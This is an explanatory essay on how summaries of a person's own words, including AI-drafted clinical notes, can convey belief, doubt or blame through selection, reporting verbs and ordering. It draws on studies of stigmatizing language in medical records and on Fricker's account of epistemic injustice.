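# Whose perspective an AI summary carries when it rewrites a person's own words

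## How can a summary take someone's side?

A summary of somebody's own account, such as a patient's description of pain or a citizen's answer to a public consultation, is often the only version that anyone reads later. Professionals used to write nearly all such summaries themselves, but language models now draft many of them. An ambient AI scribe, for instance, records a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician then checks and signs. Even a draft with no errors can lead a reader to believe the person more, or less, than a recording of the conversation would have.

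Suppose a patient tells a doctor, "It's still a ten. I took the tablets like you said and they don't touch it." The patient is the speaker. The doctor is the recorder, the professional who writes or signs the record. The readers may include the next doctor, a pharmacist, an insurer, a lawyer and the patient, who in the United States has a legal right to see the note. The hospital is the institution that commissions the record and decides what it is for. If software drafts the note, there is also a summarizer, which is the AI model together with its instructions and output template.

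These parties want different things from the same two sentences. *Beyond Words* (Wilfand and Grubbs, 2026) points out that a medical chart is at once a legal document, a justification for medical decisions and a source of patient education. The doctor may want the note to show that the first prescription was reasonable. The patient presumably wants the next doctor to know that it did not work. *Fairness for Whom?* (Shandilya, Dash and colleagues, 2021) observed that earlier research on fair summaries had considered only the people who wrote the source texts, not the people who read the summaries. That paper studied collections of tweets, where the main parties are writers and readers. A consultation also has a recorder who took part in the conversation and whose advice is being discussed ("like you said").

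### Why shortening forces choices

Summarization systems can be extractive, abstractive, or a mixture of the two. An extractive system copies selected sentences from the source. An abstractive system, as *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes it, distills the key information and rewrites it concisely. Language models generally write abstractive summaries unless someone instructs them to quote.

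Copying is safer for accuracy, but it still leaves things out. *GenerationPrograms* (2025), a study of how to trace generated answers back to their sources, found that extractive summaries scored highest on faithfulness, meaning that the source supports every statement in the summary. Abstractive summaries overlapped more with the reference answers. An extractive summary that kept only the patient's first sentence would record the severe pain but omit the failed treatment. If it kept only the second sentence, "it" would have nothing to refer to. *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) calls that second fault incomplete coreference and lists it among five ways in which copied sentences can mislead. Another of the five includes summaries that the source fully supports but that give readers a wrong impression through biased selection.

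Any summarizer with a word limit has to rank the content, even if no one has told it how. Trienes and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, tested how 13 models do this. They had the models summarize medical-trial abstracts, sections of research papers and meeting transcripts at lengths from 10 to 200 words, then checked which questions about the source each summary could still answer. Content that a model keeps even in a ten-word summary must be a high priority for it. These priorities were very stable from run to run and broadly similar between models, but they matched human experts' ratings only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.24 (1 would be perfect agreement). For instance, three physicians all gave a trial's statistical results the top rating, but the models tended to leave those results out of shorter summaries. The models'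 own stated ratings also matched what their summaries kept only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.33.

The experts also disagreed among themselves, the texts were technical, and the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures are weak evidence of how a newer model would summarize a patient's words. But newer models also seem likely to have an order of priority that nobody wrote down.

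### Four operations that carry a point of view

A writer or program summarizing someone's words decides what to include, how to reword and attribute it, and what order to put it in. Each choice can favor or disfavor the speaker. The clearest examples come from medical notes, because researchers have studied their wording closely.

Selection is the easiest to overlook because the reader never sees what is missing. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Words Matter* (2018) describes an experiment in which more than 400 trainee doctors and medical students read one of two notes about the same invented patient, a man with sickle cell disease in severe pain. In one note, his girlfriend is by his side but will need to go home soon. In the other, she is lying on the bed with her shoes on and asks for a bus token. Both could describe the same visit, and the shoes and the token have nothing to do with sickle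 cell disease. The notes differed in many such details, and readers of the harsher one chose less aggressive treatment for the pain.

Rewording replaces the speaker's terms with somebody else's. *Implying implausibility and undermining versus accepting peoples' experiences of suicidal ideation*, a study of psychosocial assessments in emergency departments, mentions a patient whose suicide attempt was recorded as "impulsive", a description she did not accept. According to the study, such changes are likely to go uncontested and may shape how later practitioners understand the patient. Milder rewording can matter too. If a patient says of their tablets "they don't touch it" and this becomes "inadequate relief", the new wording implies that the tablets helped, but not enough, and a reader might reasonably raise the dose instead of changing the drug.

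Attribution shows the reader whose word a statement rests on. Writers can attribute a statement with quotation marks, reporting verbs such as *says* or *claims*, and evidentials, the broader class of wording that marks information as coming from the speaker without the recorder vouching for it (*reportedly*, *per patient*). *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility* (Beach, Harrigian and colleagues, 2025) contrasts "she says she has a headache" with "she has a headache". The first is noncommittal, while *claims* and *insists* cast doubt on the speaker's sincerity. *Poor historian*, a stock medical phrase, casts doubt on the speaker's competence to give an account. Quotation marks are harder to interpret because they can preserve the patient's voice or work as scare quotes. One of the paper's examples of quotation conveying doubt is a patient whose pain is "still a 10".

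Reporting verbs can convey doubt about what a person said. Lee, Aysola and colleagues (2024), in *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt*, searched 54,936 hospital admission notes and found that *reports* and *denies* each appeared in about 42 percent of them, and *claims* in fewer than 0.3 percent. Most clinicians probably don't notice verbs as common as the first two, though doubt markers as a group are more frequent in the notes of Black patients than of white ones. Lee and colleagues also propose "more neutral" versions, such as changing "She claims her last drink was 3 weeks ago" to "Her last drink was 3 weeks ago". This may not be neutral, because the new sentence asserts something the doctor did not see. Another of their rewrites turns "Patient does not believe that hepatitis C is active" into "Patient does not have active hepatitis", which presents a belief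 as a medical finding. Removing the attribution is also a choice, because it puts the recorder's authority behind the speaker's statement.

The order of statements can affect how a reader connects them. Beach and colleagues cite a note saying that a patient "reports adherence to meds but doesn't know Lasix dosing" (Lasix is a diuretic). Both halves may be true, but the word *but* can lead the reader to treat the second as evidence against the first. This is a form of framing, which means selecting and wording facts in a way that makes one reading more salient than another.

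### One remark, four summaries

All of this can happen in a single line of a clinical note. Here are four invented summaries of the patient's remark about the tablets, with the words that create the slant in bold.

| Stance toward the patient | Summary | How the wording does it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Pain **remains** 10/10 **despite** taking the tablets as directed. | No reporting verb, so the recorder vouches for both the pain and the tablets; *despite* points to the treatment as the problem. |
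| Distance | Patient **reports** 10/10 pain and **states** that the tablets, taken as directed, give no relief. | Every fact rests on the patient's word. |
| Doubt | Patient **insists** pain is **"still a ten"** and **claims** to have taken the tablets. | Two doubting verbs and scare quotes; the lack of relief has dropped out. |
| Blame | Patient **failed** the tablets and **continues to complain** of 10/10 pain. | The patient is the subject of *failed*, and the symptom has become a complaint. |

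A doctor could defend any of these. The patient did give the pain a ten and did assert that they had taken the tablets. *Failed* is common medical shorthand for a treatment that did not work, and a doctor who writes it may mean only that. Another doctor will probably understand it that way automatically, but the patient reading it at home may not.

The believing version has its own problem, because it states as fact that the patient took the tablets, which the doctor did not see. If it later emerges that nobody collected the prescription, that version was wrong and the distancing one was not. All four summaries also leave out the word "you". The patient said that the tablets were the doctor's idea. "As directed" shows that the patient followed a direction but not who gave it, and the last two summaries don't mention a direction at all.

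Doubt is sometimes warranted, because patients misremember and some mislead, and Beach and colleagues do not want to stop doctors from recording this. They suggest that doctors be specific when a patient cannot give a clear history, for example by writing "patient is uncertain of some details" instead of *poor historian*. The doubting summary falls short of that standard because it signals disbelief without giving the next doctor a reason for it.

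### Why faithfulness does not settle the matter

Checks on AI summaries focus on faithfulness. The evaluation guidelines in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) divide failures into four types: material from outside the source, wrong names or numbers, wrong relations between things, and outright contradiction. A note that the patient had rated the pain a seven, or had stopped the tablets, would fail. So would *noncompliant*, the usual medical word for a patient who does not follow advice, since this patient described following it. The four summaries in the table would probably all pass. The guidelines count unsupported opinions and biases as outside material, and they mention wrong verbs, but only verbs that distort the relation between entities. *Claims* adds nothing that a checker would find missing from the transcript, because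 the patient did claim it.

One could extend the definition of faithfulness to cover attitude, so that *insists* counts as unfaithful to somebody who was only answering a question. That would help against the doubting and blaming versions, but it would not decide between wording that accepts the patient's claim and wording that only attributes it. The transcript establishes that the patient said the tablets did nothing, but not whether that was true. Under the strictest reading of "support", a model would always choose the noncommittal wording and attach *reports* to everything patients say about themselves. Deciding how much belief a speaker deserves requires information from outside the text.

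News summaries show the same gap between accuracy and perspective. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, compare two one-sentence summaries of the same article. The human-written one reports a study's finding that burgers and sausages in South Africa contained donkey, water buffalo and goat meat. The machine-written one describes the country as "hit by a growing scandal" over meat products. Both are compatible with the facts. Of the 27 systems tested, several large models framed their summaries this way more often than human writers did, even in health and science, where the human rate was 31 percent. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) used a cruder measure on media interviews and product reviews, checking whether the summary changed the sentiment between positive, neutral and negative. Most models changed it in 14.5 to 16 percent of summaries,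 and one small model did so in 34.5 percent. Both studies used models that are now well behind the best, and neither measured whether a reader believes the speaker, so the rates are a poor guide to today's clinical drafts.

### Where a summarizer's defaults come from

A summarizer with no instructions about belief still has to use some wording, and that wording comes partly from its training text. Language models learn to write by predicting text, so a model trained partly on clinical notes will tend to reproduce their verbs. Doctors have written *denies* and *complains* for nearly 200 years, according to Lee and colleagues. A model can pick up this convention without having anything like an opinion of the patient.

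Developers then train the model further, partly on preference ratings, in which people mark the better of two answers. The raters' taste in tone and content influences what the model writes, but how much these ratings affect the treatment of speakers is unclear. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) measured how this later training as a whole affects the topics that come up in open-ended answers. The odds of a mention of renewable energy were about 45 times higher for a large model after this training than for a smaller one before it, while social and political approaches became rarer. Some of that difference comes from model size, and answering a question is a different task from summarizing a person's words. Still, training that can push whole topics into or out of an answer could plausibly do the same to parts of a patient's story.

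The prompt can override much of this. *Fane at SemEval-2025 Task 10* (2025), an entry in a competition on how news articles portray people and organizations, contains two prompts for summarizing an article. One instructs the model to use a "factual and neutral tone", and the other to "mirror the language and implicit bias of the article itself". Applied to the patient's remark, the mirroring prompt would probably produce something close to the believing summary, perhaps with some of the exasperation left in. The neutral prompt would more likely produce the distancing one, because clinicians treat *reports* as neutral, so asking for neutrality still affects how far the summary endorses what the patient said.

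Many clinical notes follow a template called SOAP, for subjective, objective, assessment and plan, which the American physician Larry Weed devised. According to *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing*, the "subjective" section holds symptoms, history and anything else the patient or a caregiver provides, and the "objective" section holds the clinician's observations, laboratory results and imaging. In an example from *Novel Note Templates to Enhance Signal and Reduce Noise in Medical Documentation*, a patient reports a headache and poor sleep (subjective), and the examination shows normal vital signs and tender temples (objective). The assessment draws on both. The division helps the next doctor see which statements come from an examination or a test. But Wilfand and Grubbs object that labeling the patient's account subjective and the clinician's objective assumes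 that clinical language is neutral.

A model that fills in this template has to put the patient's pain rating of ten under "subjective". That heading has the same effect as a reporting verb, even in the believing summary, which doesn't use one. If the doctor remarks that the patient "appears comfortable", that goes under "objective", although it is also one person's impression. The patient's rating can't be moved to "objective" because no instrument measures how much something hurts.

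## What do medical records show about how patients' words are written down?

AI summarizers in hospitals work from notes that people wrote, so the way those people write is a sensible baseline. For *Physician Use of Stigmatizing Language in Patient Medical Records* (2021), Park, Saha and colleagues read 600 notes by 138 doctors, chosen at random from a year of notes at one American internal medicine clinic. Four in five of the patients were Black. They copied out every passage that seemed to express a feeling about the patient and grouped the passages, stopping when another hundred notes produced no new groups.

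The doctors' language fell into five negative categories and six positive ones. In the negative categories, doctors questioned patients' credibility, disapproved of their reasoning or behavior, stereotyped them by race or class (one quoted a patient saying that a bandage got "a li'l wet"), portrayed them as difficult, or emphasized their own authority ("I have instructed him to"). In the positive ones, they complimented patients, approved of what they had done, said they enjoyed treating them, gave reasons that reduced blame, added personal details such as a dog's name, or described decisions as shared.

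One doctor wrote that a patient "had neglected to refill her blood pressure medication". Another wrote, "She has not been taking iron because it makes her constipated." Both patients missed their medicine, but only the second note gives the patient's reason. A summary that left out that reason would still be true, but it would make her look careless.

The sorting was often difficult because the researchers could not know what a doctor had felt while writing. They instead asked how another clinician might read the passage, which doesn't settle whether the doctor was being unfair. In one of their examples of questioned credibility, a doctor listed several made-up drugs, and the patient said she was taking them. The doctor's note casts doubt on her account, but it also gives the next doctor a good reason to check her medication list some other way.

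### Explicit doubt in 13 million notes

Beach and colleagues searched a much larger set of notes, but only for expressions of doubt or praise about patients' credibility. They analyzed 13,065,081 notes about 1,537,587 patients, written by 12,027 clinicians between 2016 and 2023 in one mid-Atlantic US health system. They counted *adamant*, *claims*, *insists*, *drug-seeking*, *malingering* and *secondary gain* (a hidden benefit from being ill) as doubt about sincerity, and *poor historian* and its variants as doubt about competence. They counted phrases such as *good historian* as praise.

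A plain word search would have made many mistakes, because the same word can serve different purposes. "He insists he has stopped drinking" casts doubt on what the patient said, while "he insists on being seen by a cardiologist" only makes him sound demanding. The researchers therefore had people label thousands of excerpts and trained a language model to tell such cases apart. The model was 92 percent accurate.

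Undermining terms appeared in 0.82 percent of notes and supporting terms in 0.26 percent. Undermining terms appeared in roughly 0.7 percent of notes about white patients and 1.1 percent of notes about Black patients. The table gives adjusted odds ratios, which compare the odds of finding such language in a note about each group with the odds for white patients. The ratios are adjusted for age, gender, insurance, interpreter use, certain diagnoses, clinician type and department. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

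| Patients, compared with white patients | Any undermining term | Doubt about sincerity | Doubt about competence | Supporting term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.29 | 1.16 | 1.50 | 0.82 |
| Hispanic | 0.99 | 0.88 | 1.20 | 0.95 |
| Asian | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 1.30 |

Black patients fare worse than white patients in every column, and the gap is widest for competence. But the other two rows do not consistently show doctors believing white patients most. For example, notes about Asian patients contained less doubt about sincerity and more praise than notes about white patients. Beach and colleagues suggest that doctors may expect patients they perceive as foreign to give a poor history, and so remark on a good one. They also suggest that shallower conversations leave fewer occasions for suspicion. The study did not test either explanation.

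Terms about drug-seeking were less common in notes about Black patients than in notes about everybody else, although every other undermining term was more common. The researchers suspect that doctors know the stereotype and avoid the phrase. If so, doctors using a notorious word less often would be poor evidence that the attitude behind it has changed.

The size of the Black–white gap depends on the adjustments. The unadjusted odds ratio was 1.55. It fell to 1.46 after the researchers accounted for demographic differences, and to 1.29 after they added clinical differences, including diagnoses of substance use disorder and severe mental illness. Those diagnoses could give a doctor legitimate reasons to be cautious about a patient's history. But clinicians also make the diagnoses, and if bias affects who receives one, the last adjustment removes some of the bias the researchers were trying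 to measure.

Beach and colleagues interpret the remaining gap as testimonial injustice, in which prejudice lowers a speaker's credibility. They add that they cannot judge any individual doctor and could not check which patients were telling the truth. They also say the explicit terms are only a small part of the problem, since doctors can convey doubt in subtler ways. That seems likely, but the subtler ways are also the hardest to distinguish from ordinary medical prose.

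This language is associated with diagnosis as well as race. *Physician Attitudes Embedded Within Electronic Medical Records* compared notes about 511 patients with a serious mental illness and 511 without one, matched for age, sex and race. Doctors questioned credibility in 5.1 percent of the notes about patients with a serious mental illness and 1.8 percent of the notes about the others. They also complimented or approved of the patients with mental illness about twice as often. UChicago Medicine's *Opioid use stigma may underlie clinician biases* describes a study in which patients with sickle cell disease were about as likely to be described negatively as patients with opioid use disorder, and more likely than Black patients or patients with chronic pain. Most people with sickle cell disease have no opioid use disorder, but many take opioids for pain.

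Some of the wording in medical records comes from the institution's forms rather than the clinician. *Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use in the Safety Net* searched 93,107 notes from the largest municipal hospital system for low-income patients in the United States. Stigmatizing terms were most common for patients with several illnesses, no housing, or a drug or alcohol problem. As part of its response, the hospital system is running a pilot program to replace "substance abuse" with "substance misuse" in frequently used templates. A clinician who filled in the old template would have recorded "substance abuse" whatever they thought of the patient.

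### How the definition changes the count

Lee and colleagues found doubt language in 71 percent of their 54,936 admission notes, about 87 times the share that Beach and colleagues reported. The hospitals and types of note differ, but most of the gap probably comes from the word lists. Lee and colleagues searched for 13 terms, including *denies*, *reports*, *states* and *complains*. Beach and colleagues had counted such words, along with quotation marks, in an earlier study of one internal medicine clinic. They left both out of their later, larger study because clinicians often use them without expressing doubt.

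The two studies' findings are much closer on explicit doubt. Only two of Lee and colleagues' 13 terms, *claims* and *believes*, directly make a statement sound less certain, and even together they must have appeared in less than 1 percent of the notes. The doctors in both places seem to have written fairly similar notes, but the researchers counted different words as doubt.

In *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record*, Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou (2022) searched 48,651 admission notes at one hospital for stigmatizing terms about diabetes, substance use and chronic pain, which they took from published guidelines and studies. They reported at least one term in 2.5 percent of the notes. Notes about Black patients were 0.67 percentage points more likely to contain one than notes about white patients. The variation did not come from a few harsh writers. More experienced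 doctors used the terms slightly less.

The 2.5 percent is hard to interpret, though. The list includes *failure*, which appeared 25,899 times, presumably often in phrases like "heart failure". If all those uses had counted, the 1,197 flagged notes would have averaged more than 20 each, and the paper does not explain which ones it left out.

A program that reads whole sentences can recognize "heart failure" as a diagnosis, but people still have to define the categories it looks for. *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes* (Hulchafo, Scroggins and colleagues, 2025) applied such a program to the records of 18,646 patients who gave birth at two hospitals. The program found stigmatizing language in the notes of nearly half the patients, but it found notes questioning a patient's credibility for only 16. It performed worst on that category, so the true number could be much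 higher.

Researchers can classify the same word very differently. Lee and colleagues count *endorses* as doubt, but Hulchafo and colleagues include it in an example of positive language, in a category for wording that records the patient's viewpoint impartially. Hulchafo and colleagues also list "Complained of itching on palms/soles" under *difficult patient*, although itching seems a reasonable thing to mention.

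| Study | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hulchafo and colleagues | Questioned credibility, according to a sentence classifier | 0.1% of patients |
| Beach and colleagues | Explicit doubt about sincerity or competence | 0.82% of notes |
| Himmelstein and colleagues | Listed stigmatizing terms for three conditions | 2.5% of notes |
| Hulchafo and colleagues | Any of four kinds of stigmatizing language | 49.3% of patients |
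| Lee and colleagues | Any of 13 attributing or doubting terms | 71.0% of notes |

The studies differ in what they count as well as in their definitions. The birth study counted patients, who had about 11 notes each, and included anyone with a single such sentence in any note. Beach and colleagues counted notes, and their patients had eight or nine each on average. If no patient had more than one undermining note, about 7 percent of patients had one, so "under 1 percent" of notes somewhat understates how many people the language affects.

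### Are "denies" and "complains" neutral?

There are good reasons not to count these words as expressions of doubt. Medical students learn them from teachers and senior colleagues as part of how a note should sound. They can also be useful, because the next doctor can learn from "denies chest pain" that someone asked and the patient said no. If a note never mentions chest pain, nobody may have asked. And if doctors write *denies* about everyone, a colleague has little reason to read suspicion into it.

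Lee and colleagues reply that doctors do not use the words equally for Black and white patients. After adjustment, the odds that a note contained at least one of the 13 terms were 1.21 times as high for Black patients as for white patients. The earlier clinic study by Beach and colleagues found a similar figure, 1.25. The gap in Lee and colleagues' study persisted when they allowed for the length of the note. They also checked words like *a* and *the*, where a gap could have pointed to a general difference in how doctors write about the two groups, and found no such gap.

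This counts against the idea that the words are pure habit, but it is weaker evidence that doctors disbelieved their patients. To validate their list, the researchers checked whether each word marked the source or certainty of a statement, which *denies* nearly always does. They did not test whether the doctor disbelieved the patient. They also did not adjust for whether the patient was admitted through the emergency department or for a planned stay. An emergency admission probably involves more questions about symptoms, and so more uses of *denies* and *reports*, whoever the patient is. If Black patients were admitted that way more often, that would explain some of the gap.

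The effect on readers is also uncertain, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. Wilfand and Grubbs, who teach medical students about such wording, contrast a patient "with 10/10 pain" with one "stating he has 10/10 pain", and say the second version makes the pain sound subjective and even suspicious. Patients might agree, but the survey that Lee and colleagues cite doesn't isolate reporting verbs. Of 22,959 patients who had read their notes, 10 percent had felt judged or offended by something in them, which could be any kind of wording, and reporting verbs may account for little of it.

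It seems more accurate to call *denies* and *reports* attribution, and to keep "doubt" for terms like *claims*. A racial gap in attribution would still matter, because it would mean that doctors vouch for some patients' accounts more readily than for others', even if they never consciously disbelieve anyone.

### Checking a record against the conversation

Large studies of notes cannot show whether a note departs from what the patient said, because the researchers have no recording to compare it with. *Implying implausibility and undermining versus accepting peoples' experiences of suicidal ideation* draws on video recordings of 46 psychosocial assessments in an English emergency department and the medical records that followed, and analyzes five cases in detail.

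The patient whose record used the word "impulsive", referred to as Laura, had taken an overdose. When the practitioner asked what she had intended, she said, "To kill myself." He asked whether she had acted on the "spur of the moment", and she did not agree. Later he suggested that it was "more of an impulsive thing". She answered that she had had enough of people picking on her.

The letter to Laura's family doctor states that she "told us" she took the overdose impulsively. "Impulsively" was the practitioner's word, but *told us* presents his interpretation as Laura's own testimony, and a reader of the letter would have no reason to suspect otherwise. A search for doubting verbs would miss this because *told us* sounds respectful, if anything.

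One line in the transcript does support the letter. Later in the assessment, the practitioner said that an upset had "caused this impulsive um behavior", and Laura said "Yeah." The researchers describe this as minimal agreement, and it came after she had twice declined to accept the description. Someone checking the letter for faithfulness might still accept that "Yeah" as support. Laura probably came closest to expressing her own view in a different answer, when she said that she sort of wanted to die and sort of didn't, because she had two children to live for, an ambivalence that the word *impulsive* leaves out.

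Practitioners treated impulsive acts as less serious than planned ones, and the researchers argue that the word "impulsive" helped to justify not referring Laura to mental health services. She had mentioned wanting a rapid response team if the thoughts returned. The written risk assessment leaves this out and advises her to talk to somebody kind, such as her landlord, or ring a helpline.

The researchers chose Laura's case because it was especially clear, so it doesn't show how often this happens. They also did not interview the practitioners about these assessments. Staff in such departments are under pressure to ration scarce services, and the researchers think some may recast patients' accounts without realizing it.

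### What the wording does to the next reader

The best evidence that wording affects other clinicians comes from the experiment with the two sickle cell notes. In *Do Words Matter?*, Goddu, O'Conor and colleagues (2018) recruited 413 medical students and residents (qualified doctors still in training) at one academic hospital, 54 percent of those they approached. They randomly gave each participant either the neutral or the stigmatizing note. Participants then completed a questionnaire about their attitudes toward the patient, scored from 7 to 35. The residents also answered two questions about how they would treat his pain, with a combined score from 2 to 7.

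The journal later published corrected results in *Correction to: Do Words Matter?* (2019). Readers of the stigmatizing note had an average attitude score of 20.3, compared with 25.1 for readers of the neutral note. For pain treatment, the averages were 4.7 and 5.3, with higher scores meaning more intensive treatment. The difference in treatment scores is modest, but it came from reading a single note. Readers were randomly assigned to a version, so the notes must have caused most or all of the difference.

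It is less clear which words were responsible, because the experiment tested all the differences between the two notes together. The harsher note describes the man as insisting that his pain is "still a 10", while the neutral one records that he still has 10/10 pain. The harsher note also describes him as refusing his oxygen mask instead of not tolerating it, calls his medicine a narcotic instead of an opioid, and includes unflattering details about his social life. A summarizer that added only a *claims* or an *insists* might have a much smaller effect, or none that a study of this size could detect.

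According to The Nation's Health, a public health newspaper, some participants worried that doctors quote patients to signal that they have low social status or are untruthful, although medical schools sometimes encourage quotation. Park and colleagues, several of them clinicians, had also learned to quote patients. They object to doctors who put words in scare quotes and then defend the practice as preserving the patient's voice.

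Some evidence suggests that a single phrase can affect how clinicians judge a patient. Park and colleagues cite experiments in which clinicians read about either a "substance abuser" or a person "having a substance use disorder". Those who read "substance abuser" were more inclined to think the person was culpable and deserved punishment, and less inclined to think they needed treatment. However, a label like that is blunter than a reporting verb and describes the whole person.

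All of these experiments measured what clinicians say they would do for hypothetical patients. The evidence from real care is only correlational. Patient Safety Learning's *Stigmatizing language, patient demographics, and errors in the diagnostic process* (2024) summarizes a multicenter study that reviewed hospital patients' records for signs of diagnostic error. MDedge, a medical news site, reports that stigmatizing language appeared in the records of 8.2 percent of patients with a diagnostic error and 4.1 percent of those without. The association remained after adjustment for factors such as race.

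The harsh wording may have misled later doctors, as the sickle cell experiment would suggest. But patients with confusing symptoms are harder to diagnose and may also frustrate the people treating them more often. Or a doctor who had stopped listening may have both missed the diagnosis and written the harsh note, in which case more polite wording would not have helped the patient.

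## When is rewording someone's account an injustice?

A doctor who discounts what a patient says may be prejudiced, misinformed or in a hurry, and the note can look the same in each case. The philosopher Miranda Fricker reserves the term "testimonial injustice" for the prejudiced doctor. Her chapter *Testimonial Injustice*, in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the book that named the subject, discusses how someone can be wronged "specifically in her capacity as a knower". Beach and colleagues used her term for the racial gap in doubting language, but her conditions are hard to check from a note.

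### Less belief than the evidence supports

According to Fricker, a listener's ordinary duty is to believe a speaker to the degree that the evidence suggests the speaker is telling the truth. A speaker who is believed less than that has a credibility deficit, which is a testimonial injustice if it comes from the listener's prejudice. Fricker is most concerned with prejudice about social identity, such as race or class, that also affects the speaker in other parts of life, such as work and the courts.

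Fricker's main example is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Tom Robinson, a Black man in 1930s Alabama, stands trial for raping a white girl. Whoever beat the girl led with the left fist, and Robinson's left arm is disabled, but the all-white jury convicts him anyway. On Fricker's reading, the jurors sincerely believe he is guilty, because prejudice has affected how they perceive him as a witness. In *Epistemic Injustice and the Preservation of Ignorance*, Fricker (2016) adds that prejudice can work unconsciously, even when it conflicts with the listener's own beliefs.

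Other causes of a credibility deficit don't qualify as testimonial injustice. Fricker imagines an ethicist who looks up a fellow ethicist online, wrongly concludes that he is a medic, and so gives too little weight to his views on moral philosophy. Her mistake is innocent, and he suffers no testimonial injustice. The same holds even if her search was hopelessly careless, because a stupid mistake does not insult him as a knower.

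*Medical misogyny* (O'Donovan, Devaney and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient called Kathy, whose periods were so heavy that she felt too faint to stand. Four medical professionals suggested that she was struggling with anxiety, and by her account one doctor told her she was imagining all her symptoms. After nine months she pushed for an ultrasound scan, which showed uterine fibroids (growths in the womb), and she needed surgery. She also had anemia. A summary of an early visit that read "anxious about her periods" would have discounted her account by turning a physical symptom into a state of mind.

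O'Donovan and colleagues call this a clear case of testimonial injustice, rooted in a stereotype of ill women as anxious and unreliable. This is plausible because four professionals gave the same explanation. But the later diagnosis doesn't prove it, since doctors also miss fibroids for ordinary reasons, and on Fricker's account they should be judged by the evidence they had at the time.

In a published conversation, Fricker and Law discuss deficits so severe that "it's as if the person hasn't said anything at all". A summary can have that effect just by omitting a remark.

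### No category for the experience

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* places hermeneutical injustice at an earlier stage, before anyone decides whether to believe the speaker. In Fricker's account, it has three conditions: a person has an experience that she needs to understand or explain to somebody, the shared concepts don't fit it, and they don't fit because people like her have had less than a fair chance to contribute to them. Fricker calls this lack of a fair chance hermeneutical marginalization.

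Her best-known case is Carmita Wood, an American woman who suffered sexual harassment at work before there was a term for it. Wood found the treatment upsetting, intimidating and confusing, but she knew these words did not capture it. She later met with other women to talk about such experiences, and the group came up with the term "sexual harassment". Before then, an accurate summary of Wood's account would have listed her feelings without showing what connected them. Her harasser also lacked the concept, but he benefited from its absence.

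Sometimes a speaker has a concept that the institution lacks. Fricker takes an example from Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*, in which a religious fanatic stalks a man named Joe. Joe understands what is happening, but the police form has no box for it. Software that filled in the form from Joe's statement could get every entry right and still leave out the stalking. The word "stalking" appears many times in any current language model's training data, so the omission would come from the form.

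Fricker treats the case of Joe, an educated, white, middle-class man, as the most minimal one possible because he is hardly marginalized. A form that lacks a box someone needs has a design fault, which becomes an injustice when the box is missing because the people who need it had no say in what went on the form. No individual has to be at fault for this, so Fricker looks for remedies in policy and institutions as well as in better listening.

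### Replacing a concept the speaker already has

Critics objected that marginalized groups often have good concepts that others ignore. Goetze (2018) calls this situation hermeneutical dissent in *Hermeneutical Dissent and the Species of Hermeneutical Injustice*. In *Relational Knowing and Epistemic Injustice* (2012), Gaile Pohlhaus describes how people in dominant positions may refuse to acknowledge concepts that marginalized people have developed from their own experience, and so misunderstand whole parts of the world. Kristie Dotson named the resulting wrong contributory injustice. The speaker offers a workable concept, but the listener keeps using the dominant one, and the speaker's contribution is lost.

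Fricker replies that her theory always allowed for concepts that work within one group but fail outside it, though she agrees they deserve more attention. The remaining disagreement is mostly about blame. She accepts that a listener who resists an unfamiliar concept may be at fault, but only for their part in a wider injustice, whereas Dotson's term puts more weight on the refusal itself.

One of Fricker's examples shows how this could happen in a summary. Mike and Trevor Phillips, writing about the children of Caribbean immigrants in postwar Britain, explain that they never interpreted racial hostility as "rejection", because they did not think that accepting or rejecting them was up to Britain. They were citizens, and the issue was whether others would treat them as such. If an interviewee said this and the summary read, "Participant felt rejected by British society," it would describe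 his experience using a concept he had refused to apply to it, even though it sounds sympathetic.

The letter that called Laura's overdose impulsive is similar, since it replaced her description with the practitioner's. But Dotson's term may not apply, because Laura was defending her own account of one night, not a concept that a community had worked out together.

### Are ill people especially exposed?

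Kidd and Carel (2016), in *Epistemic Injustice and Illness*, argue that chronically ill people are especially vulnerable to both of Fricker's injustices, partly because of stereotypes. Others may assume that illness has clouded a patient's thinking or taken over their life, or may see the patient as a "moaner". Such stereotypes can survive evidence against them, because a patient who gives a clear account may seem to be just having a good day.

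The rest is about how healthcare works. Appointments are short, staff follow standard protocols, and few patients see the same person for long. Kidd and Carel cite a 1984 study of 74 office visits in which doctors first interrupted after an average of 18 seconds and let only 17 patients finish their opening statement.

They also draw on the philosopher Christopher Hookway, who noticed that prejudice can affect whether people trust someone's judgment about what is relevant. Doctors routinely ask patients about symptoms and side effects, but less often let them decide what the consultation should be about. Incontinence, for example, may matter enormously to a patient but seem medically minor to the doctor. When patients describe feeling estranged from their own bodies, staff may classify this as "subjective" or "non-medical" and do nothing about it. A summarizer told to keep only "clinically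 relevant" content would probably apply the same standard.

Kidd and Carel think that most ill people can describe these experiences well enough, but that the descriptions have little or no influence on clinical decisions. Ill people's situation is therefore closer to the Phillipses' than to Carmita Wood's.

The argument is stronger on how patients go unheard than on why. The interruption study does not show that doctors interrupted out of prejudice, since a doctor with a full waiting room may interrupt everybody. Della Croce (2023), in *Epistemic Injustice and Nonmaleficence*, cites more direct evidence about attitudes. In studies where doctors ranked diseases by prestige, they consistently put conditions such as fibromyalgia, which causes chronic pain, at the bottom. But a doctor could rank a disease low and still believe the patients who have it. Kidd and Carel limit their claim to chronic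 bodily illness and do not say that ill people are always reliable.

### Can a model with no prejudice wrong a speaker?

Fricker holds that the "ethical poison" of testimonial injustice has to come from the listener's judgment. A language model may have nothing that counts as prejudice, and it may not even judge credibility. If a draft note contains the word *claims*, the next reader is the one who doubts the account. In Tom Robinson's trial, the summarizer would be closer to the prosecutor, who plays on the jury's prejudice, than to the jury, except that the prosecutor does it deliberately.

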